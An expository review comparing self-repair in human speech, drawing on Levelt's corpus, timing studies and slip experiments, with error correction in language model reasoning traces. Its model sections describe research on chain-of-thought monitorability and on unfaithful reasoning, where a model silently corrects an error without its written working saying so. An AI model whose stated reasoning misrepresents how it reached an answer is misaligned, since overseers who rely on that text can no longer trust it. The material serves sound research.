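# Covert and Overt Self-Repair in Language Model Generation

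## What self-repair is and what makes it overt or covert

Self-repair is a correction speakers make to their own words while still talking, without anyone else pointing out the mistake. Psychologists and linguists have studied it in speech for decades. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, do something comparable when they generate text. For example, a model may make an error partway through a calculation and later give the right result, with or without writing that it made a mistake.

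In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) recorded Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. One speaker said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". This repair is overt because anyone listening can tell that "pink" replaces "left".

The other case comes from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a school arithmetic problem to a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The researchers inserted a false sum, 3 + 4 = 6, into the working, and the model continued from it to 10 eggs left for sale and $20 a day. In its final answer, the model added the same three and four to get 7 and arrived at the correct figure,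 $18. Neither the working nor the answer mentions the change. The researchers saw this pattern often enough to name it hidden self-correction.

### The parts of a repair

Levelt's sentence has all the parts of a full repair. The reparandum is the stretch that needs correcting, here "left", though it can be as small as one speech sound or as long as a whole passage. The speaker carries on for three more syllables ("again to") before the interruption, the moment when the flow of speech breaks off. The editing phase that follows contains only an "uh" here, but speakers also say "sorry" or "rather", or just pause. In the repair proper, the speaker goes back to "from", one syllable before the error, and replaces "left" with "pink". Other speakers stop sooner, as in "right of pink is a black, er a blue point", an example from Levelt (1984), in *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech*, where the interruption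 comes straight after the wrong word.

Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, define two intervals that describe the timing of a self-repair. The error-to-cutoff time runs from the start of the wrong word to the moment speech stops, and the cutoff-to-repair time runs from that moment to the start of the correction. Researchers use these intervals to work out whether a speaker caught an error by hearing it or caught it earlier.

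The egg problem has a reparandum (3 + 4 = 6) and a repair proper (3 + 4 = 7), but no interruption or editing phase. Between the reparandum and the repair, the text continues fluently through two more steps of arithmetic and a stated conclusion.

Conversation analysts draw the boundaries of repair more widely. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), prefer "repair" to "correction" because people also break off when nothing audible is wrong, as in "the bell r- the doorbell rang". They also ask who started the repair. In one of their transcripts Dan confirms that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers "Well he was". Dan corrected himself, but Roger prompted it. The equivalent for a model is a user who types "are you sure?", and since that is outside feedback, the correction that follows is not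 self-repair in the narrow sense. (Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also say "self-repair" when components make up for one that an experimenter has switched off, which is a separate matter.)

### How a language model writes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token and passes it to the next layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hidden state draws only on the layer below it and never on later tokens. The model uses the last token's hidden state in the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system then draws one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the procedure.

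In symbols, the model gives a text of N tokens the probability

P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

so every token depends on all the tokens before it, including any wrong ones. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, call this process irrevocable: once the system has drawn a token, the model cannot revise it. The token stays in the context, the text that the model takes in at every later step, and a false 3 + 4 = 6 goes on influencing what comes after it. A speaker is in the same position with a word already spoken. Someone typing, who can press backspace, is not.

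Most language models write strictly left to right, but some systems can change tokens they have already generated. Gat and colleagues' method goes back over a window of recent tokens and may replace some of them, and *Reviser* (2026) describes a model that has Delete among its possible actions. Diffusion language models start from a text full of blanks and fill it in over several passes. As *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) points out, a later pass can revise a token that no longer fits. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes two ways of doing this. LLaDA2.1 overwrites a token when its top prediction for that position has changed and is probable enough, while other methods turn the token back into a blank for a later pass to fill. In all these systems, an error can disappear from the finished text, although a log of the edits would still show it.

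A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes it as working memory. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back on the next pass. Developers train reasoning models specifically to work this way on long problems.

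In the models that Phan and colleagues studied, special markers open and close the trace, and the final answer comes after the closing marker. While the model writes its answer, the question and the trace are still in the context, and the hidden states at those earlier positions remain available to the layers above them. The model can copy the $20 from the trace, or it can go back to the three eggs and the four. A correction therefore does not have to be written out, because information about an error can affect later tokens through the hidden states without appearing as words.

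### Overt, pre-output and unacknowledged repair

Three features of the output separate the cases.

| Case | Error appears in the output | Later output has the corrected version | Words acknowledge the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overt repair | Yes, at least in part | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-output repair (covert) | No | Yes, and it is the only version | No |
| Unacknowledged repair (covert) | Yes | Yes | No |
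| Announced correction that changes nothing | Yes, or there was no error | No change | Yes, or they announce a check |

"Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black", from Levelt's recordings, is a very clear example of overt repair. A repair can also be overt without an apology. In the sentence about pink and left, the "uh" and the return to "from" are enough to withdraw the wrong word. Models mark repairs with stock phrases, many of which begin with "wait" or "however". *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) includes the example "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%".

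A covert repair is one that no words acknowledge. There are two kinds, which leave very different evidence. In a pre-output repair, the speaker or model replaces the error before it reaches speech or text. In a model, a wrong word could be the leading candidate in the middle layers but not in the last, or a wrong result could form in the hidden states over several tokens and be replaced before the model has to write it down. In an unacknowledged repair, the error remains in the text and later text departs from it without comment, as in the $18 answer.

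Research on models has several names for unacknowledged repair. Phan and colleagues' "hidden self-correction" covers cases where the error remains through the end of the trace and is corrected only in the final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) use a broader term from earlier work, "restoration error", which also covers silent corrections at a later step of the reasoning. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) call a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identifies its error and unfaithful if it recovers without any text that does so. This is nearly the distinction between overt and unacknowledged repair. But "faithful" also suggests that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and a model could mention an error and still misdescribe how it fixed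 it. "Overt" and "unacknowledged" describe only what appears in the text.

A model may also announce a correction that changes nothing, as when it writes "wait, let me double-check" and then keeps the same answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) calls a reflection corrective if a wrong answer becomes right, and confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether it was right or wrong. In an example from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) alter numbers in a model's earlier working, and the model gives a wrong answer even though the working also contains a correct check of the solution. They call a step like this check decorative, meaning that altering it makes almost no difference to the model's final answer.

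None of these is a repair, but anyone who counts repairs by searching for the word "wait" will include them all. A reflection that confirms a right answer is not a fault either, since there was nothing to fix.

### Two meanings of "covert repair"

The speech literature uses "covert repair" in two easily confused senses. Levelt (1983) called a repair covert if the speaker broke off and then resumed without altering, adding or dropping any word or part of a word. His examples include "Then right, uh, grey" and "an orange dot, orange dot". Such repairs can be heard and counted on a tape, but Levelt concedes that one usually cannot work out what the speaker was checking. The speaker may have reacted to a false alarm when there was no error.

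Later authors use the term for a repair that the speaker completes before starting to say the word, so the repair can't be heard. Nooteboom and Quené, in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* (2019), call these repairs unobservable and note that they are also called "prepairs". "Pre-output repair" means the same thing when applied to speech.

*The covert repair hypothesis* (Postma and Kolk, 1993) connects the two senses by proposing that hesitations and repetitions are side effects of internal repair, because fixing the plan for an utterance interferes with pronouncing it. If this is right, Levelt's hesitations are symptoms of repairs in the later sense, and Gauvin and Hartsuiker accordingly call pauses and repetitions "indications of covert repairs". But a repair that went smoothly might produce no symptom, and people also hesitate for other reasons, such as hunting for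 a name. Readers therefore need to know which sense an author means before they can interpret a claim that covert repairs are common or rare.

A language model generates each token in one pass through the same number of layers, whether or not the leading candidate changes along the way. A last-moment substitution therefore does not cause even a pause, so finding a repair made before output requires examining the model's internal computation.

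### Detecting, correcting and saying so

Levelt treats noticing trouble and producing the repair as separate steps. In his account, a monitor compares what the speaker is saying with what the speaker meant and with general standards of correct speech, and raises an alarm if they don't match. The speaker then builds the new utterance. Telling the listener about the trouble, with a "sorry" or an "uh", is a further step, and people can manage some of these steps without the others. One speaker in the transcripts of Schegloff and colleagues notices the trouble and makes it public but never fixes it, getting as far as "whether you- whether you- who you sent-" before giving up and swearing.

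For models the three need separate definitions, because the evidence for each is different:

- **Detecting** an error means that the hidden states differ depending on whether the text contains one. This is a weak notion, since information can be present in a network without anything later making use of it.
- **Correcting** means that later output has the right version.
- **Reporting** means that words in the output acknowledge the error.

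A model may correct an error without detecting it. When the model wrote its final answer about the eggs, it could have ignored the trace and solved the problem again from the question. The text would be the same and would still count as an unacknowledged repair, because the definition concerns the text. But the model would not have detected that 6 was wrong. Phan and colleagues test for this possibility.

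A model can also report an error without detecting one. For example, it may write "Wait" only because the word is common in reasoning traces. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and reporting separately, using a classifier that reads hidden states for the first and the confidence the model states in words for the second. It also tests whether the internal signal can be used to improve the answer.

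Drift is the gradual departure of a model's output from the task, facts or manner it began with, such as a summary that turns into commentary over several pages. (Korbak and colleagues use the word differently, for the movement of chains of thought away from readable English during training.) Drift differs from repair because it has no reparandum in Levelt's sense. No single word marks where it begins, so there is no distance from error to correction to measure. It can still resemble unacknowledged repair, since in both cases the model departs from what it wrote earlier without comment. Telling them apart requires a standard from outside the text, which is the correct answer in the eggs example and usually the original instructions in a long task.

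## Recorded speech: what speakers correct aloud and how quickly

The basic counts of overt repair come from Levelt's recordings of people describing patterns of coloured dots. He asked 53 Dutch-speaking adults to describe 53 patterns each, clearly enough for someone with only the tape to draw them. In the 2,809 descriptions he found 959 repairs, about one for every three descriptions. One speaker made a single repair in the whole session and another made 49. A speaker with few repairs may have made few errors or missed most of them.

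Levelt sorted the repairs by what the speaker seemed to be fixing:

| What the repair did | Repairs | Share | Example, in translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected an error | 399 | 42% | "Right to yellow, uh to white" |
| Improved wording that was merely inappropriate | 290 | 30% | "with a blue spot, a blue disc" |
| Changed nothing (covert in Levelt's sense) | 236 | 25% | "straight to, uh yellow" |
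| Switched to a different message | 10 | 1% | "We go straight on or… We come in via red" |
| Too confused to classify | 24 | 2.5% | |

These shares are approximate. At least two judges classified each repair, and the pair with the most repairs in common (514) initially agreed on 73% of them.

Nearly all the error repairs, 369 of 399, replaced a wrong word, often the name of a colour. Another 22 fixed a sentence that the speaker could not finish grammatically. Only eight corrected a mispronunciation, the kind of error that most of the timing studies below measure.

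In 290 repairs, speakers changed wording that was inappropriate but not false. Some chose a more specific word, for example by changing "blue spot" to "blue disc". Others removed an ambiguity, for example by changing "in the middle" to "in the middle of the paper", or made a phrase consistent with what they had said before. The number of repairs is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors, and some errors are never repaired at all.

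Levelt knew the colour of every dot, so he could also count the wrong colour names that speakers left uncorrected. Speakers corrected 218 of the 472 wrong names, or about 46%. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite reanalyses of slips that Meringer published in 1908, in which speakers corrected 70–80% of sound errors and 50–63% of word errors. But Meringer wrote his examples down from memory, and he may have noticed a slip more readily when the speaker corrected it. I put more weight on Levelt's figure because it comes from tape recordings and a complete check against the patterns, though it covers only colour names in one kind of task.

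### Why hesitations are poor evidence

A quarter of the corpus consists of what Levelt called covert repairs. In 167 of them, the speaker stopped, said something like "uh" and carried on. In the other 69, the speaker repeated one or more words. Levelt made very little use of these cases because the wording doesn't change, so a false alarm sounds exactly like a successful repair.

He concluded from them only that if speakers sometimes hesitate over a word before saying it, they can probably attend to some form of speech they have not yet produced. He regarded this as an argument for inner speech, though an insufficient one.

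Colour words give a further reason for caution. Levelt compared 187 fully analysable colour-name corrections with 69 hesitations and repetitions around colour words (coincidentally the same number as the repetitions above). The errors mostly looked like confusions of meaning. Speakers often mixed up similar colours, above all by saying "orange" for pink, and they were not reliably more likely to get rarer Dutch colour names wrong. Hesitations, however, were more frequent before rarer names (rank correlation −0.74), as would be expected if speakers hesitated because they couldn't immediately find the sound of the word.

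The direct comparison between the two distributions fell just short of statistical significance, so it is inconclusive. But it suggests that many hesitations occur because the speaker is slow to find a word, without having a wrong one in mind. Counting all 236 cases as errors caught early would therefore probably include many ordinary searches for a word.

### Do speakers stop as soon as they notice?

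To estimate from a recording when a speaker noticed an error, a researcher has to assume something about what the speaker did next. Levelt used the Main Interruption Rule, which holds that speakers stop talking immediately when they notice a problem. Kormos (2006) notes in *The structure of self-repairs in the speech of Hungarian learners of English* that Nooteboom first proposed the rule in 1980. "Immediately" allows for a reaction time, which Levelt put at about 200 milliseconds (ms) or less.

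Levelt's data count against the idea that speakers who notice an error finish the phrase before stopping. Speakers who continued past the wrong word did stop at the end of a phrase in 66% of cases, while phrase endings fell at only 58% of matching points in sentences without a repair. But if they had kept talking in order to finish the phrase, speakers who stopped right after the wrong word should have been less likely to stop at a phrase ending, and they were more likely to, at 74%.

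Levelt concluded that people notice more errors near the ends of phrases, and he checked this with the colour names. Speakers corrected about 15% of wrong colour names that came well before the end of a phrase and 57% of those at the very end. One plausible reason, which Nooteboom and Quené attribute to Levelt, is that planning the message takes up attention early in a phrase, so speakers have more left for checking later.

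Levelt found one exception to the rule. Speakers broke off inside the trouble word in 23% of error repairs but only 7% of repairs to inappropriate wording. He argued that speakers tend to finish a word that is merely imprecise because cutting it short would signal to the listener that it is wrong. Kormos reports that studies of French speakers and of people speaking a second language found the same tendency.

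In the other 77% of error repairs, the speaker did not cut the wrong word short. Levelt kept the rule by assuming that these speakers had not noticed the error in time to do so. He could not test this assumption with his data, because he knew only where each speaker had stopped and used the rule itself to infer when the speaker had noticed the error.

The words speakers use when they interrupt themselves fit Levelt's account fairly well. He took "uh" as a sign that the trouble was still recent. When speakers broke off inside a wrong word and used an editing term, it was "uh" 70% of the time. When they had continued past the wrong word, it was "uh" only 21% of the time, and they usually chose a more deliberate term, such as "no" or "or". But speakers used no editing term in 42% of repairs, which left the listener with only the new wording to go on. A search of the transcripts for "sorry" and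 "uh" would miss all of these repairs.

### Listening to oneself

The rule is only about stopping. Levelt's theory of how speakers notice errors, called perceptual loop theory, holds that they check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people.

In this account, a speaker starts with a message, finds words and grammar for it, and works out how to pronounce them. The result is inner speech, a plan for pronunciation that the speaker can attend to before saying it aloud. The speaker interprets this plan as if someone else had said it and compares its meaning with the original message. If the message was BLUE and the plan contains "red", the speaker becomes aware of the mismatch. After saying the word, the speaker can hear it and make the same comparison again, relying on the same understanding of language.

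Levelt considered an alternative in which people can monitor the separate steps of production directly, for example by checking each word as they retrieve it. He preferred the perceptual loop partly because people can already detect errors in what others say, so the theory needs no second set of error detectors. He also thought that speakers have conscious access only to what they meant to say and to the finished product, not to the steps in between.

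His third argument came from the corpus. In 110 of the 369 word-error repairs, the speaker went on for at least one syllable after the wrong word, and for nearly four on average. Levelt argued that if people could check a word at the moment of retrieving it, it is unclear why they would notice the mistake only after retrieving several more. This argument depends on the Main Interruption Rule, since without it, a speaker who talks on for four syllables may have noticed the error after one. Levelt called none of his evidence decisive, and later experiments (discussed in the next section) have produced mixed evidence for the theory.

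### Cutoffs that come too soon for hearing

Levelt measured delays in syllables. With times in milliseconds, researchers can ask whether a speaker had time to hear the error at all.

Gauvin and Hartsuiker estimate that someone who catches an error by ear takes between 350 and 400 ms to hear the word, recognise it and stop talking. The lower figure is the sum of the settings in Hartsuiker and Kolk's 2001 computer model of Levelt's theory. Nooteboom and Quené list these settings as 50 ms to hear the word, 100 to recognise it, 50 to compare it with the intended word and 150 to stop.

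Speakers often stop much sooner. In "v- horizontal", an example of Levelt's that Gauvin and Hartsuiker repeat, the speaker says only the first consonant of "vertical" before stopping. The fragment is too short for the speaker to have heard the mistake and reacted to it, so the speaker must have noticed something wrong in the speech plan.

The most precise timings come from slips that researchers deliberately provoke. In *Self-monitoring of speech errors*, Quené and Nooteboom reanalysed experiments in which participants silently read pairs of Dutch words such as "bon zet" and "bek zeef", which led them to expect b followed by z. Participants then saw "zaal boom" and a prompt to say it aloud within 900 ms. Some said "baal zoom" instead. Across four experiments, 433 participants made 1,803 slips of this kind and repaired 483 (27%).

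The error-to-cutoff times of those repairs formed two clusters, with peaks at 133 and 592 ms. Quené and Nooteboom divided them at 425 ms, which put 371 repairs in the early group and 112 in the late one. Plug and Carter (2014), in *Timing and tempo in spontaneous phonological error repair*, draw on several earlier studies to estimate that speakers fall silent 150 to 250 ms after noticing an error. On that estimate, someone who stops 133 ms into a wrong consonant noticed the problem before starting to say it.

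The two clusters may correspond to Levelt's two opportunities, with the early repairs coming from inner speech and the late ones from hearing. *Some properties of mental speech preparation as revealed by self-monitoring* (2024), by the same two researchers, again finds a gap of about 500 ms between early and late detections. However, it pools responses from earlier published experiments, so it is better seen as a more thorough analysis of the same kind of evidence than as an independent confirmation.

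Plug and Carter, by contrast, found no sign of two peaks in 368 repaired mispronunciations from spontaneous Dutch conversations, interviews and meetings, even after adjusting for word length. The great majority of speakers stopped around 350 ms into the word and around 200 ms after the first wrong sound. These times are close to the lag for stopping and don't clearly point to either route.

The experimental task may explain some of the discrepancy. All the provoked slips involved the first consonant of a short word, and participants had less than a second to respond, whereas errors in conversation can come anywhere in a word of any length. Plug and Carter's result also doesn't rule out a second way of noticing errors, because two ways could produce overlapping times that merge into a single peak. I think the very short cutoffs are good evidence that people catch some errors before speaking,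 but that the two peaks have so far been shown only for provoked slips.

### Corrections without a pause

The second interval, from cutoff to repair, was harder for Levelt's account to explain. In his later work he assumed that speakers plan the correction after they stop. If so, there should always be a gap before the repair.

*Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* (Blackmer and Mitton, 1991) reported the first timings of repairs in spontaneous speech, taken from 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many of the corrections came sooner after the cutoff than any existing model predicted, and Plug and Carter describe a substantial proportion as having no delay at all. Blackmer and Mitton concluded that people can plan a correction while still talking, and that the Main Interruption Rule did not fit their data.

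Later studies found the same thing. After excluding the few repairs that contained an "uh" or similar filler, Plug and Carter found that 16% of the corrections in their sample began without a pause. Nooteboom and Quené, who had people recite tongue twisters, also found far more gaps of zero than a smooth spread of times would produce. They suggest that in these cases the right word was available before the speaker stopped.

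Plug (2016), in *Informativeness, Timing and Tempo in Lexical Self-Repair*, explains the inference with repairs such as "I'm going by ca- by bus". If "by bus" follows "ca-" with no gap, the speaker must have started planning it before breaking off. Plug also takes such cases to be errors that the speaker caught in inner speech. I don't think the missing pause is enough to show that, because a speaker could hear a mistake, keep talking while working out the correction, and stop when it was ready. The error-to-cutoff time has to be short as well. Plug's conclusion is reasonable here because "ca-" is so brief, but it would not be if the speaker had continued for another three words.

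*How speakers interrupt themselves in managing problems in speaking* (Seyfeddinipur, Kita and Indefrey, 2008) directly supports the idea that people keep talking after they notice a problem. It describes a choice every speaker then faces between stopping at once and talking on until the correction is ready. Stopping at once keeps the wrong words to a minimum but leaves a silence while the speaker works out what to say. Talking on avoids the silence but produces more wrong or useless words.

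Seyfeddinipur and colleagues identified 448 repairs and divided them into major ones, such as starting the sentence again, and minor ones, such as correcting one sound. Major repairs should take longer to plan, so if speakers stopped as soon as they noticed a problem, the silence before these repairs should be longer. The researchers concluded from the intervals they measured that speakers stop when they are ready to produce the repair, and that speakers prefer fluency to accuracy.

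It is still unclear how general this is. In Hartsuiker and Kolk's model, very short gaps can occur without any strategy, because the speaker starts to stop and to plan the correction at the same moment. Stopping takes 150 ms, and the correction may be ready by then.

In Plug and Carter's data, speakers who went on longer with a mispronounced word then tended to pause longer, although the relationship was weak. This also fits poorly with the idea that people always delay stopping while they prepare a correction, because those who stopped later would have had at least as much time to prepare and should not have paused longer. Perhaps people wait when the correction is hard to find and stop at once when it is easy, as it usually is with a mispronunciation. Nooteboom and Quené similarly think that speakers can stop very quickly but sometimes delay, for example because they have no correction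 yet.

If speakers even occasionally keep talking after noticing an error, the time from error to cutoff is only an upper limit on how long they took to notice it. A cutoff after 130 ms still shows early detection, since speakers can't stop for an error before noticing it. A cutoff after 600 ms might mean that the speaker heard the error, or that the speaker caught it in inner speech and kept talking for half a second. Researchers who count only fast cutoffs as early detections will therefore tend to underestimate how many errors speakers catch early.

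### Errors that leave nothing on the tape

Recordings are good evidence about overt repair because researchers can use them to count corrections, see what people correct and time both intervals. Researchers can also estimate how many spoken errors go uncorrected if they know what the speaker should have said, as Levelt did with the dot patterns his speakers described.

Recordings cannot show how many errors people fixed before speaking. Levelt's speakers said 472 wrong colour names and corrected 218. Suppose they had planned 944 wrong names and replaced half of them before speaking. The tape would contain the same 472 errors and 218 corrections, but speakers would have fixed 73% of their errors instead of 46%. The recordings, including the hesitations in them, give no evidence for one figure over the other.

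Very fast cutoffs show that people can notice an error before saying it. But in every fast cutoff in a corpus, the speaker still said part of the wrong word. Researchers disagree about whether speakers often stop before any of the word comes out, and Nooteboom and Quené think they rarely do.

A corpus study can also miss repairs that speakers make without acknowledging them. Someone who called a pink dot orange, then called it pink a moment later without comment, would presumably appear in Levelt's count as having made one uncorrected error. The repair would be on the tape, but his categories didn't include this kind of repair. An error replaced before speech leaves no evidence on the tape, so experimenters looking for such errors have had to design tasks in which they know in advance which mistake a speaker is likely to make.

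## Speech experiments: errors caught before they are spoken

To find errors that people replace before speaking, psychologists provoke particular slips and look closely at the trials on which people gave the right answer.

### Provoking a slip

The best-known task is SLIP (Spoonerisms of Laboratory Induced Predisposition), which produced the "baal zoom" slips described earlier. A spoonerism swaps the first sounds of two words, as in "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen". In an English example from *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, participants silently read "barred dorm" and "bought dog". They then see "darn bore" and a signal to say it aloud, and some say "barn door" instead.

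The number of silent pairs varies, so participants can't predict when they will have to speak. When the signal comes, they have the correct plan for "darn bore" and a competing plan with the sounds in the practised order. The experimenter can choose words that make the slip harmless or embarrassing.

Even so, slips are often rare. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020) elicited them on 0.67% of trials in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms Is Associated With Altered Medial Frontal Negativity*. They mention an earlier experiment with a rate of 10%, but that figure included partial slips, and the researchers had selected participants who were prone to slips.

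### Slips that would be obscene

Motley, Camden and Baars (1982) used the task to compare pairs such as "tool kits", which becomes obscene when the first sounds swap, with pairs such as "tool carts", which doesn't. Participants made the obscene slips less often. The priming may work less well when it leads to a word that people avoid in a laboratory, so this result alone doesn't show that participants caught any slips before saying them.

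The researchers therefore also measured galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies arousal. This response was larger on taboo trials, even when participants made no slip. Nooteboom and Quené (2008) read this as showing that the taboo words were present in inner speech before participants edited them out.

The timing is uncertain, though, because skin conductance typically takes a second or more to rise. Someone could say "tool kits" without difficulty, notice afterwards how close it was to an obscene phrase, and produce the same response. The skin measure shows that the obscene phrase came to mind at some point, but not that it did so before the person spoke.

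The time people take to start speaking is useful evidence, since anything that delays an answer must happen before it begins. Robert, Weiblen and colleagues (2024), in *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, ran a German version of the task with 19 patients and a comparison group of 23 people. Both groups started correct answers later on taboo trials than on neutral ones. The comparison group also made only about 5 taboo slips, compared with about 35 neutral ones.

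A delay could still have a simpler cause, because taboo words attract attention. People are slower to name the ink colour of a swear word even though they have no slip to suppress. Dhooge and Hartsuiker tested this explanation in *How Do Speakers Resist Distraction?* (2011) by having people name pictures while ignoring a printed word. If taboo words merely grabbed attention, people should blurt them out more often than neutral words, whereas if speakers check their words before saying them, they should blurt out fewer taboo words and take longer to answer. The results fitted the second account.

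Recordings of brain activity have been less consistent. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues tested 32 students, who made about 44 neutral slips and 21 taboo ones. On taboo trials, electrodes over the front of the head picked up a more negative signal 600–800 ms after the word pair appeared, while participants were still waiting for the cue to speak. But the difference was clear at only one of the six electrodes tested, and the overall comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.094).

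Robert and colleagues could not reproduce the 2020 result. They found a difference 250–400 ms after the signal to speak, but only in the patients with Tourette syndrome. Severens and colleagues had reported a difference about 600 ms after the signal in healthy students. Robert and colleagues suggest that their older, mostly male participants may react differently to swear words than the young women who made up most of the 2020 sample. That is possible, but the three studies found effects at three different times, so they do not yet establish a reliable brain signature of a suppressed slip.

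The finding that people make fewer taboo slips than neutral ones is not entirely secure either. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues note that Severens and colleagues found more taboo slips than neutral ones, with slips on only about 1% of trials. *Running away from phonological ambiguity* reports a French version of the task in which 55 participants made 37 slips in all, with no significant difference between the two kinds. With so few slips, a handful more or less can change the result. The delay in correct answers is better evidence than the slip counts, because every correct trial contributes to it.

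### Errors in silence and under noise

Researchers also study inner checking by asking people to recite tongue twisters silently. People still report making mistakes. Gauvin and Hartsuiker invite sceptical readers to try it with "a quick witted cricket critic", repeated three times, as fast as possible.

These reports show that people can notice errors in speech they only imagine, but nobody else can check what they report. It is also unclear how closely silent recitation resembles the plan behind ordinary speech. When people say tongue twisters aloud, they tend to swap similar sounds, but Oppenheim and Dell (2008) found no such tendency in the slips people reported when reciting silently. They concluded that inner speech contains the consonants and vowels but little of their finer detail, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate.

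With masked speech, the researcher can hear the error and the speaker can't. Participants talk while loud noise in their headphones covers their own voice. In an experiment by Lackner and Tuller, which Gauvin and Hartsuiker summarise, the results depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Detected with normal hearing | Detected under noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place: the wrong part of the mouth, such as t for k | 92% | 84% |
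| Voicing: the voice on instead of off or the reverse, such as b for p | 72% | 19% |

The 84% for place errors may not all reflect inner speech, because a speaker can feel the tongue touch the wrong place, and some sound also reaches the ear through the bones of the skull. Voicing errors are harder to feel. If people could inspect a complete plan of each word, they should have found both kinds of error, so the fall to 19% for voicing errors suggests that much of the success with place errors came from touch. The fall also fits Oppenheim and Dell's view that inner speech carries little detail at this level. The 19% may be closer to what inner checking achieves by itself, at least for voicing errors.

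Postma and Noordanus compared silent speech, mouthed speech, speech masked by noise and normal speech. People reported about as many errors in each of the first three conditions and more in normal speech, so hearing themselves helped them detect errors. Lackner and Tuller found that people detected errors faster without hearing them, as one would expect if people can check their speech internally before the sound arrives.

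In all these experiments, participants noticed errors they had already made, either aloud or in their heads. None of the results shows that anyone replaced a wrong word with the right one before speaking.

### A race between speaking and stopping

Whether speakers manage this in ordinary talk depends on which is faster, starting to say a wrong word or stopping it. Hartsuiker and Kolk put numbers on the two processes in *Error Monitoring in Speech Production* (2001), which presents their computer model of Levelt's perceptual loop theory. Nooteboom and Quené list the average duration of each stage:

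| Stage | Duration |
| --- | --- |
| Working out the sounds | 110 ms per syllable |
| Selecting the plan to carry out | 100 ms per word |
| Sending the command to speak | 100 ms per syllable |
| Recognising the planned word | 100 ms |
| Comparing it with the intended word | 50 ms |
| Stopping speech | 150 ms |
| Starting to plan the correction | 50 ms |

After a speaker works out the sounds of a wrong word, selecting the plan and sending the command take another 200 ms before the word begins. Meanwhile, the monitor takes 300 ms to recognise the word, compare it with the intended one and stop speech. Speech therefore starts 100 ms before the stop takes effect. Nooteboom and Quené give the model's prediction as some 200 ms. The difference may arise because this simple subtraction ignores the way the model combines syllables and words. With either figure, the average speaker says part of the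 wrong word.

But these are averages, and real times vary. If stops come 200 ms after the start of a word on average, a few will come before the word starts. Nobody hears an error in those cases, which are the model's covert repairs.

The share of stops that fall before the word begins depends on how widely stopping times vary. If they follow a bell curve with an average of 200 ms after the word begins, about 2% of stops fall before it begins when the standard deviation is 100 ms, and about 16% when it is 200 ms.

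The model also predicts more covert repairs towards the end of an utterance. People plan words faster than they pronounce them, so the delay between planning a word and saying it grows, and the monitor has more time to check later words.

Hartsuiker and Kolk tested the model against the timing of repairs that people made aloud. The model fitted well when it included an inner check. When they removed that check and left only hearing, the model took much longer to stop than real speakers do. This is good evidence that people check their speech before hearing it, but much weaker evidence about covert repairs, because all the data came from errors that speakers had begun to say.

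### Are fully covert repairs rare?

Nooteboom and Quené argue from the shape of the distribution that few stops came before the word began. If many had, researchers would see only the part of the curve above zero, with a sharp edge at zero. In the wider bell curve, stops right at the start of the word would be about 61% as common as stops at the peak. In the narrower one, they would be about 14% as common, so few stops would be expected before the word began.

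To test this, they asked 27 students, and then another 30, to recite Dutch tongue twisters such as "water rapper roeper wallen" as fast as possible. Each student said the words three times from the screen and three times from memory. The two experiments yielded about 1,160 repaired errors. Students most often stopped between roughly 160 and 195 ms after the error began, and very few stops came close to zero. The researchers concluded that covert repairs of mispronunciations are very rare or don't occur.

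They also looked for signs of covert repair in the middle of words. Someone about to say "koene" for "koele" could stop after "koe" and then say the whole word correctly, which would sound like a hesitation. If this happened often, speakers should hesitate more when the tongue twister provokes errors in the middle of words than when it provokes them at the start. They found no such difference.

This second check is valuable because, unlike the first, it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Nooteboom and Quené fitted a lognormal curve, which can't extend below zero, so its good fit doesn't show how many cases are missing. The relevant evidence is the small number of stops just after zero.

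Each position depends on assumptions that the timing data can't settle. Hartsuiker and Kolk's model needs enough variation for some stops to come before the word, and it assumes that speakers stop as soon as they can. If speakers often wait until they have a correction ready, as Nooteboom and Quené believe, more stops come after the word has started.

Nooteboom and Quené must assume that a speaker starts talking on schedule whether or not the check has finished. If speakers sometimes hold back a word until they are sure of it, the errors they prevent never enter the distribution and can't be inferred from its shape. People reciting tongue twisters at top speed have little chance to hold anything back. The researchers allow that covert repairs may happen "by an entirely different process". They also exclude from their conclusion speech prepared in advance, which people may well repair, and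 repairs of grammar or word choice, which may be more common than repairs of sounds.

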